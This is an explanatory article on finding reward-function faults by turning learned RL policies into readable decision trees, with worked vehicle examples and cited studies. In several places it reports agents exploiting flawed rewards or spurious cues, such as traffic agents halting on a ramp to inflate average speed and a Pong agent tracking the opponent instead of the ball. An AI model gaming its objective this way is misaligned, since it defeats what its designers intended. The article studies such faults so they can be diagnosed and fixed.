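# Using explanations of a learned policy to debug reward functions

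## How a reward function produces a policy, and how it can be wrong

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error to act in a way that earns a high score. The agent receives a number after each action, and over many attempts it shifts towards actions that lead to larger totals. The reward function is the formula that produces this number, and a person usually writes it. Training produces a policy, which is the rule the agent uses to pick an action in each situation. In most current work the policy is a neural network, which people cannot read as they would a rulebook.

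Training optimizes a policy only for its score under the reward function, so a mistake in that function tends to show up as odd behaviour. To debug the reward function, engineers can turn the trained policy into readable rules, for instance with a surrogate tree (a decision tree trained to imitate the policy), and look for a rule that a competent person would reject. They then work out which part of the reward function rewards following that rule, change that part and train again.

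### States, actions and returns

Sutton and Barto (2018), in the textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, describe a robot that collects empty drink cans in an office. Its battery is either high or low. It can search for cans, wait for someone to bring one, or (on a low battery) go back to its base and recharge. Each can earns 1 point. If the battery runs flat and someone has to rescue the robot, that costs 3 points. The standard terms, with this robot in mind:

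- State, *s*: the situation the agent faces at one step. For the robot, the charge level.
- Action, *a*: what the agent does in that state, such as searching.
- Reward, *R*(*s*, *a*, *s*′): the single number the agent receives for taking action *a* in state *s* and ending up in state *s*′.
- Policy, π(*a* | *s*): the probability that the agent takes action *a* when it is in state *s*.
- Return, *G* = *R*₁ + γ*R*₂ + γ²*R*₃ + …: the total reward from now on. The discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.
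- Q-value, *q*(*s*, *a*) = E[*G* | *s*, *a*]: the return to expect after taking action *a* in state *s* and following the policy from then on.

Training searches for a policy with the highest expected return. If training finds an optimal policy, that policy takes an action with the largest Q-value in every state. Because training aims to maximize the total reward rather than the next one, a robot with a low battery may go home to recharge for 0 points instead of picking up a can.

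Whoever set the 3-point penalty decided that one rescue is exactly as bad as three missing cans. If a rescue takes a technician away from other work for an hour, the penalty is too small, and the robot may keep searching with a nearly flat battery when its owner would prefer that it recharge. A better learning algorithm will not fix this, because it will just find the wrong policy more reliably.

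Most rewards for practical tasks have more parts than this one, and designers nearly always add the parts together:

*R* = *w*₁φ₁ + *w*₂φ₂ + … + *w*ₙφₙ

Each φ measures one thing, such as progress or a collision, and each *w* is the weight on it. A measurement multiplied by its weight is called a reward term. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (He and Dragan, 2021) uses six terms for a simplified driving task, among them progress, distance to obstacles and distance to other vehicles. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) reviews 19 publications that applied reinforcement learning to driving, and draws on correspondence with authors about how they had designed their rewards. All eight teams that described their process had written down a weighted sum and then adjusted the weights or the terms by hand. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026),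 which compares automated methods of reward design, reports that most rewards written by language models are also weighted sums.

Adding the terms up requires the designer to specify exactly how much of one thing to trade for another, such as how much delay to accept to avoid one collision or how much extra fuel to use for a smoother ride. Few people know these amounts offhand.

### The reward and the intended objective

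The intended objective is what the designer wants the agent to do. The reward function is an attempt to express it. For a robot arm, the objective might be to pick up a cube and hold it at a certain height for two seconds, while the reward pays separately for reaching, lifting and holding. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* writes the designer's problem as

*R*\* ∈ arg max E[*F*(*A*(*R*))]

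where *A*(*R*) is the policy that training produces under reward *R*, and *F* is the designer's own measure of how good that policy is. So a reward is good or bad according to the behaviour that comes out of it, however sensible its wording. For the cube, *F* could be the share of attempts that succeed. For driving, nobody has a formula for *F*, and it exists mostly as people's judgement of particular drives.

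*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) treats the reward as a proxy for the true objective. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) go a little further and treat a written reward as evidence about what the designer wants, drawn from the situations the designer had in mind. Their example is a robot that should reach a target quickly and prefer dirt paths to grass. It does well when the designer tests it on dirt and grass. But the designer never thought of lava, so the reward contains no penalty for it, and the robot drives straight through lava when it encounters some.

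A reward is misspecified when it differs from the designer's objective in a way that makes behaviour the designer rejects score higher than behaviour the designer accepts. The definition requires this reversal because many inaccuracies do no harm. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) built nine flawed rewards across four simulated tasks (traffic, epidemic policy, insulin dosing and an Atari game), trained agents on each, and scored the results with a separate "true" reward. They call all nine misspecified, but training led to policies with low true reward in only five cases.

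They also sort the flaws into three kinds. In a misweighting, the reward measures the right things but gives them the wrong weights. In what they call an ontological misspecification, the reward uses a different measurement for the same idea, such as average speed instead of average journey time. In a scope error, the reward measures the right thing over too small an area. For example, a city that monitors speed only on its highways may push congestion onto local streets.

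The speed example comes from one of their experiments, in which cars on a ramp have to merge onto a busy highway and the agent controls some of the cars. The objective was short journeys, but the agent was rewarded for high average speed. Both seem reasonable. Small neural networks learned to merge, which slowed the highway traffic slightly, while larger ones learned to stop their cars on the ramp and never merge. Because highway cars greatly outnumber ramp cars, this raised the average speed, but it also raised the average journey time because the cars on the ramp were stuck. The reward was the same for all the networks, and its flaw did visible damage only when the network was large enough to exploit it.

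### A vehicle that keeps its speed

An invented problem with a single decision is enough to show the same thing in numbers. A robot vehicle is moving fast and is within 5 metres of an obstacle. It can keep its speed, swerve or brake. Its reward has two terms, progress and a cost of 100 for a collision:

*R* = progress − 100 × collision

| Action | Expected progress | Chance of collision | Expected collision cost | Return |
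|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep speed | 10 | 2% | 2 | 8 |
| Swerve | 9 | 1.5% | 1.5 | 7.5 |
| Brake | 6 | 0% | 0 | 6 |

There is only one decision, so there are no later rewards to count, and each action's expected return, in the last column, is also its Q-value. Keeping speed has the largest Q-value, so training teaches the vehicle to hold its speed a few metres from an obstacle, even though it will crash in one of every fifty such encounters. The designer rejects this behaviour when shown it. Braking, which the designer would accept, scores 2 points less than keeping speed, so the reward is misspecified.

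The training algorithm worked correctly here. The most natural diagnosis is misweighting, meaning that the reward rightly includes both progress and collisions but gives collisions too little weight. But a designer who objects to fast driving near obstacles even when it causes no collision, perhaps because it frightens bystanders, would say that the reward is missing a term. The table is consistent with both diagnoses.

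Something similar happened with Watson, the IBM system that beat human champions at the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011. At certain points, a contestant must decide how much to bet on a clue before seeing it. *Applications and Case Studies*, a later chapter of Sutton and Barto's textbook, recounts that Watson's developers had it choose the bet with the highest action value, which was its estimated probability of winning the game. They found that these bets carried "a frightening amount of risk" because one wrong answer could ruin the game. So they subtracted a small allowance for variability from each bet's value and ruled out bets with too bad a worst case, accepting a slightly lower expected chance of winning. They changed how Watson used the values it had already learned to choose bets, whereas a designer who revises the reward trains the policy again. In both cases, though, designers have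 to see the behaviour to learn that the original criterion was not quite what they wanted.

### Why the fault shows in behaviour before it shows in the formula

Braking lowers the vehicle's expected reward, even though a collision penalty of 100 looks strict next to progress of about 10. It gives up 4 points of progress to avoid a 2% chance of collision, which saves only 2 points of expected penalty. A reader can't see this from the reward function alone, because the 2% depends on the vehicle and its surroundings and has to be known separately.

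Real driving rewards have this problem on a larger scale. Knox and colleagues point out that people find it hard to put consistent numbers on drives but often easy to say which of two drives is better. So they compared a car that drives well and then crashes halfway to its destination with a car that stays parked. Anyone would prefer the parked car, but of the nine published rewards for which they could estimate the totals, seven gave the crash the higher return. They then calculated how rare crashes would have to be for each reward to score driving above staying parked. Even the strictest reward would favour driving with a car that crashed about 2,000 times as often as their rough estimate for legally drunk 16- and 17-year-olds in the United States. (One of the nine rewards came from a racing game, where real-world safety is irrelevant.) The calculation needs no trained policy, and it makes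 the fault obvious by turning a set of weights into a choice between two pieces of behaviour.

Faults in a reward function can also be hard to see because the agent maximizes the sum of rewards over time. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, asked 30 people with experience of reinforcement learning to write a reward for a small grid world in which the agent should avoid being hungry for as many steps as possible. The agent can eat only at the food and only when it is not thirsty. Thirst returns with a 10% chance at every step, and the water is in a different corner from the food. The participants only had to assign a number to each of the four combinations of hungry or not and thirsty or not, yet 53% wrote rewards whose optimal policy failed the task in at least one arrangement of food and water.

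One participant gave 1 for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for hungry only, −0.35 for thirsty only and −1 for both. The best policy under these rewards is to stand at the water and drink forever, even though they seem to rank the situations reasonably. Drinking earns 0.3 at every step. Suppose the food is nine steps away. The walk there earns about 2.7 if the agent doesn't get thirsty on the way, eating earns about 10 before thirst returns, and the walk back, hungry and thirsty, loses 9. The trip earns less than 4 points in 28 steps, while drinking would have earned more than 8. Most participants (83%) chose numbers by weighing how good each situation was on its own. Only 30% mentioned how rewards accumulate, and Booth and colleagues consider this oversight the main reason for the invalid rewards. Watching the agent stay at the water would reveal the mistake within seconds.

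A reader of the formula is also poorly placed to notice what it leaves out, as with the lava.

Behaviour is still not always easy to judge. In a small study for *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, two of its authors rated videos of trained simulated robots. Their scores agreed well on whether the robot had completed its task (a correlation of 0.83) but much less well on whether it had done so naturally (0.54). Video also doesn't show some faults, such as excessive contact force. One policy that scored well at scratching a patient's itch pressed on the arm at one point with more than 3 kilonewtons, enough to cause severe pain. A person judging a policy has to look at the right aspect of its behaviour in the right situations.

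### Iterative reward design

Designers rarely get a reward right the first time, so they propose one, train a policy on it, inspect the behaviour, revise the reward and train again. This cycle is called iterative reward design. He and Dragan describe how it usually goes for a self-driving car. An engineer picks weights that give good driving in a handful of test scenarios, later finds a scenario where the same weights give bad driving, adds it to the set and revises the weights to suit them all. Sometimes this continues after the car is on the road. In a survey of 24 practitioners by Booth and colleagues, 92% had designed their most recent reward by trial and error. Newer systems use a language model to propose and revise the reward but keep the same cycle. Repeated revision is known to risk overfitting the reward to the tests used to tune it. Each revision is also limited by the quality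 of the inspection before it. A designer who watches a few runs sees only what the policy does in the states those runs visited, and will miss the vehicle's habit of keeping speed near obstacles if no obstacle came within 5 metres.

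## Turning a learned policy into readable rules

Engineers fit a simpler model to the policy network's behaviour and read that model to find out what the policy does near obstacles, without waiting for one to appear in a test run. The simpler model is often a surrogate tree, which selects an action through a series of yes-or-no tests on the state, such as whether the nearest obstacle is closer than 5 metres.

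### Fitting a tree to a policy

The simplest method is to run the trained policy, record the state and action at every step, and fit a decision tree to the records. The usual fitting algorithm, CART (classification and regression trees), tries every feature of the state at every possible threshold and keeps the split that leaves the actions on each side least mixed. It then splits each side in the same way, down to a depth limit. Each final group of states, called a leaf, is labeled with the action the policy took most often there. A leaf with 60 states in which the policy kept its speed and 40 in which it braked is therefore labeled "keep speed", and readers can't see the 40 exceptions unless the counts are printed too.

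Recorded runs of a policy are a poor sample for training a decision tree to imitate it. Engelhardt, Oedingen and colleagues (2023) encountered this problem in *Iterative Oblique Decision Trees Deliver Explainable RL Models* with a simulated pendulum that the policy has to swing upright. A good policy gets it up quickly and holds it there, so most of the records are nearly identical, and states that the policy has learned to avoid are missing. A tree trained on these records will sooner or later make a small mistake and drift into one of the missing states, where it has no data on what the policy would do.

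An algorithm called DAgger (dataset aggregation) deals with this by letting the tree make its mistakes and then collecting the policy's answers to them:

1. Run the policy, record states and actions, and fit a first tree.
2. Let the tree control the agent for some episodes and record the states it reaches.
3. Query the original policy in each of those states for the action it would have taken.
4. Add these pairs to the data and fit a new tree to all of it.
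5. Repeat from step 2 several times, and keep the best tree of the series.

Engelhardt and colleagues compared a loop of this kind with fitting trees only to recorded runs, on seven control tasks, giving each method 30,000 samples. The loop solved all seven tasks with trees of depth 7 or less. Trees fitted only to recorded runs failed on two of the tasks, even at depth 10. One of these was landing a simulated spacecraft, which the loop solved with a tree of depth 2. The loop took about ten times as much computing time. Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, likewise found that DAgger gave better imitations than recorded runs alone, on classic control tasks and on simulated robots.

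### VIPER

DAgger counts every wrong action equally. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) shows the problem with an agent in the middle of a long corridor. A side door just before the left end leads to a prize of, say, 300 points, and the right end has a prize of 299.5. The best policy goes left and takes the door. A policy that always goes left differs from it only at the door, which the agent walks past, so it earns nothing. A policy that always goes right earns 299.5, even though it disagrees with the best policy at every step but the last. Counting wrong actions therefore makes the policy that earns nothing look like a much better imitation.

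Their algorithm, VIPER, adds a weight to DAgger. For each recorded state *s*,

weight(*s*) = *V*(*s*) − min *Q*(*s*, *a*)

where *V*(*s*) is the return the policy expects from that state and min *Q*(*s*, *a*) is the Q-value of the worst available action. The weight is therefore the cost of the worst mistake the tree could make there. Each round of VIPER goes as follows:

1. Run several episodes, with the policy in control in the first round and the latest tree in control after that.
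2. Label every state reached with the policy's own action and add it to the data.
3. Draw a new training set from the data, picking each state with a probability proportional to its weight.
4. Fit a tree to that set with CART.

After the last round, VIPER returns the tree that did best in cross-validation (a test on separate data). If the policy's training method doesn't learn Q-values, VIPER instead uses the logarithm of the probability the policy gives each action.

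The weight is based on a proof that the return the tree loses compared with the policy equals, on average, the sum of *V*(*s*) − *Q*(*s*, tree's action) over the states the tree visits in an episode. The weight assumes the worst action instead of the tree's actual one, so it can overstate the loss from a mistake but never understate it.

On the Atari game Pong, VIPER used positions and speeds as features instead of the screen image. After 80 rounds of 10 episodes each, it produced a tree of 769 nodes (tests and leaves together) that won every point, as the original network did. DAgger needed 7,967 nodes for the same score. However, *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) reports that VIPER's trees are not the best available for their size.

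For someone debugging a reward, the weight has a catch, because its Q-values come from the very reward function under suspicion. Take the vehicle again, with a reward of progress minus 100 for a collision, and add two more invented situations to the original one:

| Situation | Keep speed | Swerve | Brake | Policy's action | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open road | 10 | 9 | 6 | Keep speed | 4 |
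| Obstacle directly ahead | −40 | 4 | 6 | Brake | 46 |
| Fast, obstacle within 5 m to one side | 8 | 7.5 | 6 | Keep speed | 2 |

If all three situations are equally common in the data, VIPER samples the obstacle directly ahead 23 times as often as the obstacle to one side. This is sensible for a tree that has to drive well, since failing to brake there would be disastrous. But the situation in which the policy misbehaves gets the lowest weight because all three actions score about the same there, so a small tree may omit the distinction. To look for such faults, a designer could fit a second tree with equal weights or add extra states from the situations that matter to people.

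### Reading a branch

A surrogate tree for the vehicle might look like this (the thresholds are invented):

- Nearest obstacle 5 m away or more: **keep speed**
- Nearest obstacle closer than 5 m
  - Directly ahead: **brake**
  - To one side
    - Speed 8 m/s or less: **swerve**
    - Speed above 8 m/s: **keep speed**

A branch is one path from the tree's first test to a leaf. In the last branch, the vehicle keeps its speed when it is moving faster than 8 metres per second and an obstacle is less than 5 metres away and to one side. This branch is anomalous, meaning it ends in an action that a competent reviewer would reject under those conditions. Both thresholds come from the policy's behaviour, and neither appears in the reward formula.

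*TRIPLETREE* (Bewley and Lawry, 2021) automatically generates sentences from a tree. A factual sentence lists the conditions of a branch. A counterfactual sentence gives a small change in the state that would lead to a different action. For a driving policy, this could be "the vehicle would swerve if its speed were 8 m/s or less". The counterfactual helps a reviewer by showing where odd behaviour stops.

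### When a person can read the tree

A tree of depth *d* can have up to 2^*d* leaves, so 16 at depth 4 and 1,024 at depth 10. In Pong, a VIPER tree with 127 nodes scored 20 of the 21 possible points, and scoring all 21 took 769 nodes. Bastani and colleagues needed 9,757 nodes to get 96% of the network's return on a simulated running robot. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that a program can always list the tests behind one of a tree's decisions, but a person cannot work through a deep tree by hand.

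A large tree is hardest to use when the designer doesn't know what to look for, because they have to read all of it. A designer who already worries about obstacles can have a program print only the leaves that apply when an obstacle is within 5 metres, which may reduce a tree of several hundred nodes to a page.

Shallow trees can be unreadable too. The spacecraft tree of depth 2 has only 31 parameters against 9,797 in the network, but every test in it compares a weighted sum of all eight features with a threshold. Engelhardt and colleagues give a simpler example from balancing a pole on a cart, where a single test does the whole job:

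4.904 × position − 0.183 × velocity + 19.150 × angle + 1.520 × angular velocity ≤ −0.0003

This sum of a position, two velocities and an angle has no clear physical meaning, but changing each weight in turn and measuring the effect on the return showed that the angle mattered most and the cart's velocity hardly at all.

The features matter as much as the tree's depth. *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (Qian, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) used a network to compress the screens of two Atari games into 16 numbers and fitted trees to those. The first test in one tree is whether feature 12 is at most 14,173.283. The paper lists the features' lack of meaning as a limitation, and it would prevent a reviewer from finding anomalous branches, because a reviewer cannot reject an action without knowing the conditions it goes with. A tree can also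 use only the features it is given. If the distance to the nearest obstacle were not among them, the vehicle's odd branch could appear only through some other feature that happens to vary with distance.

Testing whether people can read a particular tree requires experiments with people, which are expensive. Kohler and colleagues propose a substitute. They distilled trained networks into about 40,000 smaller policies of four kinds (ordinary trees, trees with weighted sums, linear formulas and small networks). To compare the policies, they rewrote them as plain Python programs with every operation spelled out. They used the time to compute one action as a proxy for the effort of working out a single decision, and the program's size in bytes as a proxy for the effort of reading the whole policy.

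Trees did better than networks when measured by computing time, but a network could do better than a tree with a similar number of parameters when measured by size. The two measures can differ because a tree uses only one branch to make a decision, while someone reading the whole tree has to go through every branch. No kind of policy was best on every task. A small network gave the best balance of readability and score for the spacecraft, a tree did for Pong, and none of the small policies solved Seaquest, a game with 180 features.

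Both are reasonable measures of a tree's size, but neither depends on what the features mean, so a tree that tests "feature 12" scores the same as a tree of the same shape that tests distance. Qian and colleagues also gave 30 participants with training in reinforcement learning a tree for the game Ms. Pac-Man and some game states, and asked them over four trials which action the tree would give. They recorded accuracy, response time and trust, and concluded that their method preserves human comprehension. But a participant can correctly follow a path of numerical comparisons without learning anything about how the policy plays. Neither study tested whether people could spot a bad rule, which is a harder task.

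### Fidelity and rare states

A readable tree can still be a wrong description of the policy. The usual measure of this is fidelity, which Qian and colleagues define as the percentage of states in which the surrogate and the original policy pick the same action:

fidelity = states with the same action ÷ all states compared

Suppose an engineer compares the vehicle's tree with its policy in 10,000 states from ordinary driving. In 100 of them the vehicle is moving fast with an obstacle close by on one side, and all 100 fall in one leaf. If the tree is right in the other 9,900 states, its fidelity is 99% even though it is wrong in all 100 of the states the designer cares about most. Dangerous states are often this rare, because a competent policy avoids most of them. VIPER would not help here. If the other 9,900 states are open road, the weights in the table above cut the share of near-obstacle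 states in the training set from 1% to about 0.5%.

This error can hide a fault in the reward or suggest one that isn't there. If that leaf is labeled "brake" but the policy keeps its speed, the tree looks sensible and the designer misses the fault. If the leaf is labeled "keep speed" but the policy brakes, the designer tries to correct a fault the reward doesn't have.

Bastani and colleagues found an error of the second kind in a simplified Pong, where a paddle must keep a ball from reaching the bottom of the screen. In test games, a 31-node tree played perfectly, as the network did. A solver, which is a program that searches all possible states instead of a sample, then found a starting position near the edge of the screen from which the tree's paddle swings back and forth and may miss the ball. The network did not have this fault. The researchers repaired the tree by hand, adding one test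 at the top. This suited their purpose because they meant to use the tree as the controller.

For that purpose, a high score matters more than fidelity, and a surrogate can have one without the other. Qian and colleagues report a surrogate with 82.9% fidelity that played Ms. Pac-Man badly, and a tree with 54.7% fidelity that played Road Runner slightly better than the network it imitated. The Road Runner tree may play well, but it is close to useless as an account of the network, because the network chooses a different action nearly half the time.

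Engelhardt and colleagues also found that their trees often achieved higher returns than the original networks, likely because, they suggest, the simpler trees smooth over odd patches of action in the networks' policies, as happened in a task where a car has to get up a hill. This smoothing improves control but makes the tree a less accurate description of the network, and it hides patches that a person debugging the reward may need to see. Their loop keeps the tree with the highest return, but a designer diagnosing the network should keep the one with the highest fidelity and compute fidelity separately for each leaf.

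### Checking a branch against the policy

An engineer can check a doubtful branch by querying the original policy in the states that the branch describes. For the vehicle, the engineer collects states with an obstacle closer than 5 metres on one side and a speed above 8 metres per second, feeds each one to the network, and counts how often it keeps its speed. If the network mostly brakes, the tree is wrong, and this branch gives no reason to change the reward. If the results are mixed, the branch is too coarse, and a new tree with more data from this region may show which further condition determines whether the vehicle brakes.

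Checking whether a branch matches the network requires enough states. If the network agrees with the branch in all of 20 independent states, it could still disagree in up to about 14% of such states (at 95% confidence). With 100 out of 100 agreements, this upper limit falls to about 3%. States from the same run resemble one another, so they provide weaker evidence than the same number of independent states.

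The engineer also has to find states that can really occur, because a network's output in a state that never arises is no evidence of a fault in practice. Recorded runs are the safest source but may contain only a handful of relevant states. A simulator can start the vehicle in the right situation as often as needed. Drawing random values for each feature is easy but risky. When Engelhardt and colleagues collected training data this way, some of the states were physically impossible. Others were possible but lay in regions the network never visited in its runs, and in the hill-climbing task, trees trained on its outputs there learned wrong actions.

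For a small network, a solver can check every state in a region instead of a sample. Kohler and colleagues give the example of checking whether the spacecraft would fire its engine downwards into a crash in any state close to the ground. However, the time needed grows quickly. Bastani and colleagues calculated how far a Pong state can shift before the action changes, which took under 3 seconds per state for a tree. For a network, four states took between 12 and 649 seconds each, and the fifth was unfinished after an hour.

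### Other kinds of explanation

Designers can also look at selected episodes or moments instead of rules. *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Cheng, Yu and Xing, 2025) describes several methods that pick out the critical steps of a run. One of them, StateMask, trains a second network to replace the agent's action with a random one wherever this hardly changes the final reward, and treats the remaining steps as critical. A person who watches those steps sees the behaviour in context and may notice things that no feature records, such as a bystander jumping back.

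These methods have two weaknesses for finding reward faults. Several work from a fixed collection of runs, and Cheng and colleagues note that these have trouble judging states outside it. The methods also measure importance by the reward being debugged. The vehicle loses 0.8 points on average from a random action near the obstacle, compared with 1.7 on the open road, so StateMask's criterion would tend to miss the states near the obstacle, which a reviewer should see.

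Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that influenced a decision, could show that the policy reacts to the obstacle, but not at what distance or with which action.

Rule sets are closer to trees. Any tree becomes a rule set if one writes out each branch as a separate rule, and grouping the rules by action gives, for example, a complete list of the conditions under which the vehicle keeps its speed. That is a convenient form for a reviewer, who can go down the list and look for conditions that don't belong. In a tree, exactly one branch applies to each state. Rules that an algorithm learns separately can overlap or leave gaps, so their reader also needs to know which rule wins. (Trees that classify a policy's actions as good or bad are a different tool.)

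Bewley and Lawry's TripleTree records the policy's expected reward and what happens next, which an ordinary surrogate tree leaves out. Each leaf holds the policy's usual action, the average discounted reward that followed, the average change in the state from one step to the next, and the probability of moving to each other leaf. The algorithm chooses splits that make the actions, rewards and state changes more uniform within each leaf, then calculates the probabilities once the tree is complete.

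One of their examples is a vehicle on a straight road with a wall at each end. It receives a reward of 1.5 for hitting the left wall, nothing for hitting the right wall, and a little at every step for speed. The tree shows a small region in which the vehicle accelerates towards the right wall, because the crash has become unavoidable and it collects some extra reward for speed on the way. Value is low where a crash into that wall is close, which helps rule out the explanation that crashing there is rewarded, as a reader might think from the action alone.

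Predicting value and change as well as actions uses up leaves. With equal weight on all three, the tree eventually predicted actions almost as well as an action-only tree, but it was furthest behind at around 50 to 100 leaves, which is already about as many as a person can read. For the spacecraft task, Bewley and Lawry chose a tree of 450 leaves and read it mainly through plots. These showed that the policy's estimated reward was higher when it landed from the left, and that it took wider approaches from the right and sometimes missed the landing zone. The task and its reward are the same for left and right, so the odd behaviour here came from the training and not from the reward.

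## When an odd rule points to a fault in the reward

If the network acts as an odd branch predicts, the policy does behave oddly, but the reward is not necessarily at fault. Before changing the reward, the designer has to decide whether the action is wrong and whether the reward led the policy to it.

### Odd by whose standard

A reviewer who calls a branch anomalous is applying a standard, which can come from a safety rule, an expert's judgement or a comparison with nearby branches.

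A safety rule is the easiest to apply. If the rule is "no faster than 8 metres per second within 5 metres of an obstacle", a program can check every leaf of the tree against it. *xSRL* (Shefin, Le and colleagues, 2025) does something similar for a finished policy by estimating the total reward and the total cost of safety violations to expect after an action. If the policy picks an action for which both estimates are high, the reward conflicts with the safety rule. The violation cost is separate from the reward, so it provides an independent check. But the risk estimates in the paper's tests had errors of up to about a third, and a rule covers only the dangers that someone thought to write down.

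Experts can object to things that no rule mentions, such as a vehicle that frightens bystanders. They also tend to expect an agent to act as a person would, which is a poor guide when the agent has found a different way to do the job.

Comparing a branch with its neighbours requires less knowledge of the task. In the vehicle's tree, the vehicle swerves near an obstacle when travelling at 8 metres per second or less but maintains its speed when travelling faster, so it becomes less cautious as the danger grows. This is suspicious, but there could be a good reason for it, for instance if swerving at high speed would tip the vehicle over. The comparison also fails when a policy is wrong everywhere, since a vehicle that never slowed down would have a consistent tree.

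Sometimes the odd action is right and the reviewer is mistaken. Suppose another car is following closely, so braking hard carries a 4% chance of being hit from behind, while keeping speed carries a 2% chance of a crash. A reviewer who sees only the vehicle's speed and its distance to the obstacle will reject keeping speed, even though it is the better action. *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning* (Olson et al., 2021) cites earlier work in which people who used explanations to predict a game-playing agent's next action sometimes did worse than random guessing, because the agents succeeded in ways that people found unintuitive. A reviewer can guard against this mistake by naming the harm they expect and counting how often it happens in a simulator under each action.

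### From "the policy does X" to "the reward pays for X"

Let X be the odd action and Y the one the reviewer prefers. The argument that X reveals a fault in the reward needs five premises:

1. The policy itself takes X in these conditions, as the tree predicts.
2. The agent's observations let it distinguish these conditions from others where X is the right action.
3. Training included these conditions, so the reward had a chance to influence what the policy does in them.
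4. Training succeeded there, so X earns at least as much as Y under the current reward.
5. Y serves the intended objective better than X.

If all five hold, the reward does not rank the better action first. If X also earns strictly more than Y, the reward is misspecified. "The reward pays for X" means only that X leads to a higher return than Y. The formula may have no term for X, just as the vehicle's reward has no term for driving fast near obstacles.

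People often skip the fourth premise. Training only approximates an optimal policy, and the approximation is usually worst in rare states, where a reviewer is also most likely to find something odd.

### Comparing the two returns

A designer with a simulator can test the fourth premise directly:

1. Start the simulator in a state that the branch describes.
2. Force action X, let the policy continue to the end of the episode, and add up the discounted rewards.
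3. Return to the same state, force action Y and do the same.
4. Repeat this from many such states and average the difference.

In the original vehicle example, keeping speed earns a reward of 8 and braking earns 6. If the designer is right that braking is better, the reward function is wrong, and more training won't help.

Now take a heavier vehicle with the same reward. It has a 5% chance of a collision if it keeps its speed and 4% if it swerves:

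| Action | Expected progress | Expected collision cost | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep speed | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| Swerve | 9 | 4 | 5 |
| Brake | 6 | 0 | 6 |

Suppose the trained policy keeps its speed here too. Its tree has the same anomalous branch, but braking, which the designer wants, now earns more, so the fault is that the policy has failed to learn it. This can easily happen when a situation is rare. If the vehicle kept its speed in all 20 encounters during training, there is a 36% chance that it never crashed, and keeping speed would then have appeared to be worth the full 10 points. The remedy is to start more training episodes near obstacles and make the agent try braking there.

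The comparison needs many runs because crashes are rare and carry a large penalty. In the original example, the return from keeping speed has a standard deviation of about 14 points. With 50 runs, the average is uncertain by about 2 points, which is as large as the difference between the two actions. Reducing the uncertainty to half a point takes about 800 runs. Reading the Q-values off the agent's network is quicker, but those estimates may be wrong for actions the agent has hardly tried, and a wrong estimate may be the reason it chose badly.

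A fair test of Y also depends on how the policy acts afterwards. A policy that has never braked near an obstacle may not know how to drive on from there, and its mistakes will make braking look worse than it is. The designer can check this by training a second policy that cannot take X in those states. If the second policy gets more reward than the first under the unchanged reward function, the reward function was not the problem.

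### Other causes of an odd rule

Each of the other explanations has its own test:

| Cause | Test | Result that points to this cause |
|---|---|---|
| Surrogate error | Query the network in the branch's states | The network mostly takes a different action |
| Too little training or exploration | Compare the returns, then train longer in these states | Y earns more, and the policy switches to Y with the reward unchanged |
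| Missing state information | Compare the returns separately in states that look identical to the agent, then add the missing feature and retrain | Y earns more in some of these states, and the new policy takes Y there |
| A cue that matched the goal only in training | Alter the cue and leave the task as it was | The agent follows the cue and its return collapses |
| Reviewer's mistake | Count the outcomes the designer cares about | X has better outcomes than Y |

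Missing information can make a reward look guilty when it isn't. Suppose the vehicle has no sensor for wet roads, and 20% of its encounters with obstacles happen in the wet. Keeping speed never causes a crash on a dry road and causes one 10% of the time on a wet road. It therefore earns 10 in the dry and 0 in the wet, which averages to the same 8 points as before. Braking earns 6 in both. A vehicle that can't tell wet from dry does best by always keeping its speed, even though the reward strongly favours braking on wet roads. If the designer objects only to fast driving in the wet, the vehicle needs a sensor and the reward can stay as it is. (A simulated lunar lander with a missing feature, discussed below, raises the same issue.)

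Olson and colleagues deliberately built flawed agents for Space Invaders, a game in which a ship at the bottom of the screen shoots at descending aliens. One agent couldn't see bullets and spent most of the game hiding under the barriers. A viewer might reasonably, but wrongly, have concluded that the reward punished losing a life too heavily.

### The Pong agent that watched its opponent

The case of a misleading cue comes from *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues, 2024). The paper introduces SCoBots, agents that base their decisions on quantities people can name. A SCoBot starts from a list of the objects on the screen, with their positions and other properties, and calculates relations between them, such as distances and speeds. A small network learns to choose actions from these quantities, and VIPER turns the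 network into a decision tree.

In Pong, two paddles hit a ball back and forth, and each player tries to get it past the other. SCoBots trained on the game won comfortably, but the tree showed that an agent chose its moves by the vertical distance between its own paddle and the enemy's, and largely ignored the ball.

This worked because the game's built-in opponent follows the ball up and down with a slight delay. Delfosse and colleagues recorded 100,000 frames of random play and found a correlation of 99.6% between the heights of the opponent's paddle and the ball. The ball also flickers on the screen, so the opponent's paddle may have been the more reliable guide.

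To test this explanation, the researchers made the enemy invisible while it went on playing. Both the SCoBots and ordinary deep networks trained on the same game dropped to the level of random play. The networks' saliency maps had not revealed this dependence on seeing the enemy, because they marked both paddles and the ball, which a sensible player would also watch.

The repair was to delete the enemy from the list of objects and retrain, with no change to the reward. The new agents could play with the enemy visible or hidden. In the ordinary game they won by an average of 17.5 points, compared with 17.2 for the agents that could use the enemy's position.

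So the reward function was not at fault. In ordinary Pong, following the enemy and following the ball earn about the same reward. With the enemy hidden, following the ball earns far more, so the reward function ranks the two strategies correctly when their results differ, but training never included a game in which they did. Delfosse and colleagues compare this to CoinRun, a platform game in which the coin was always at the end of the level during training. When other researchers moved the coin, trained agents avoided it and headed for the end of the level.

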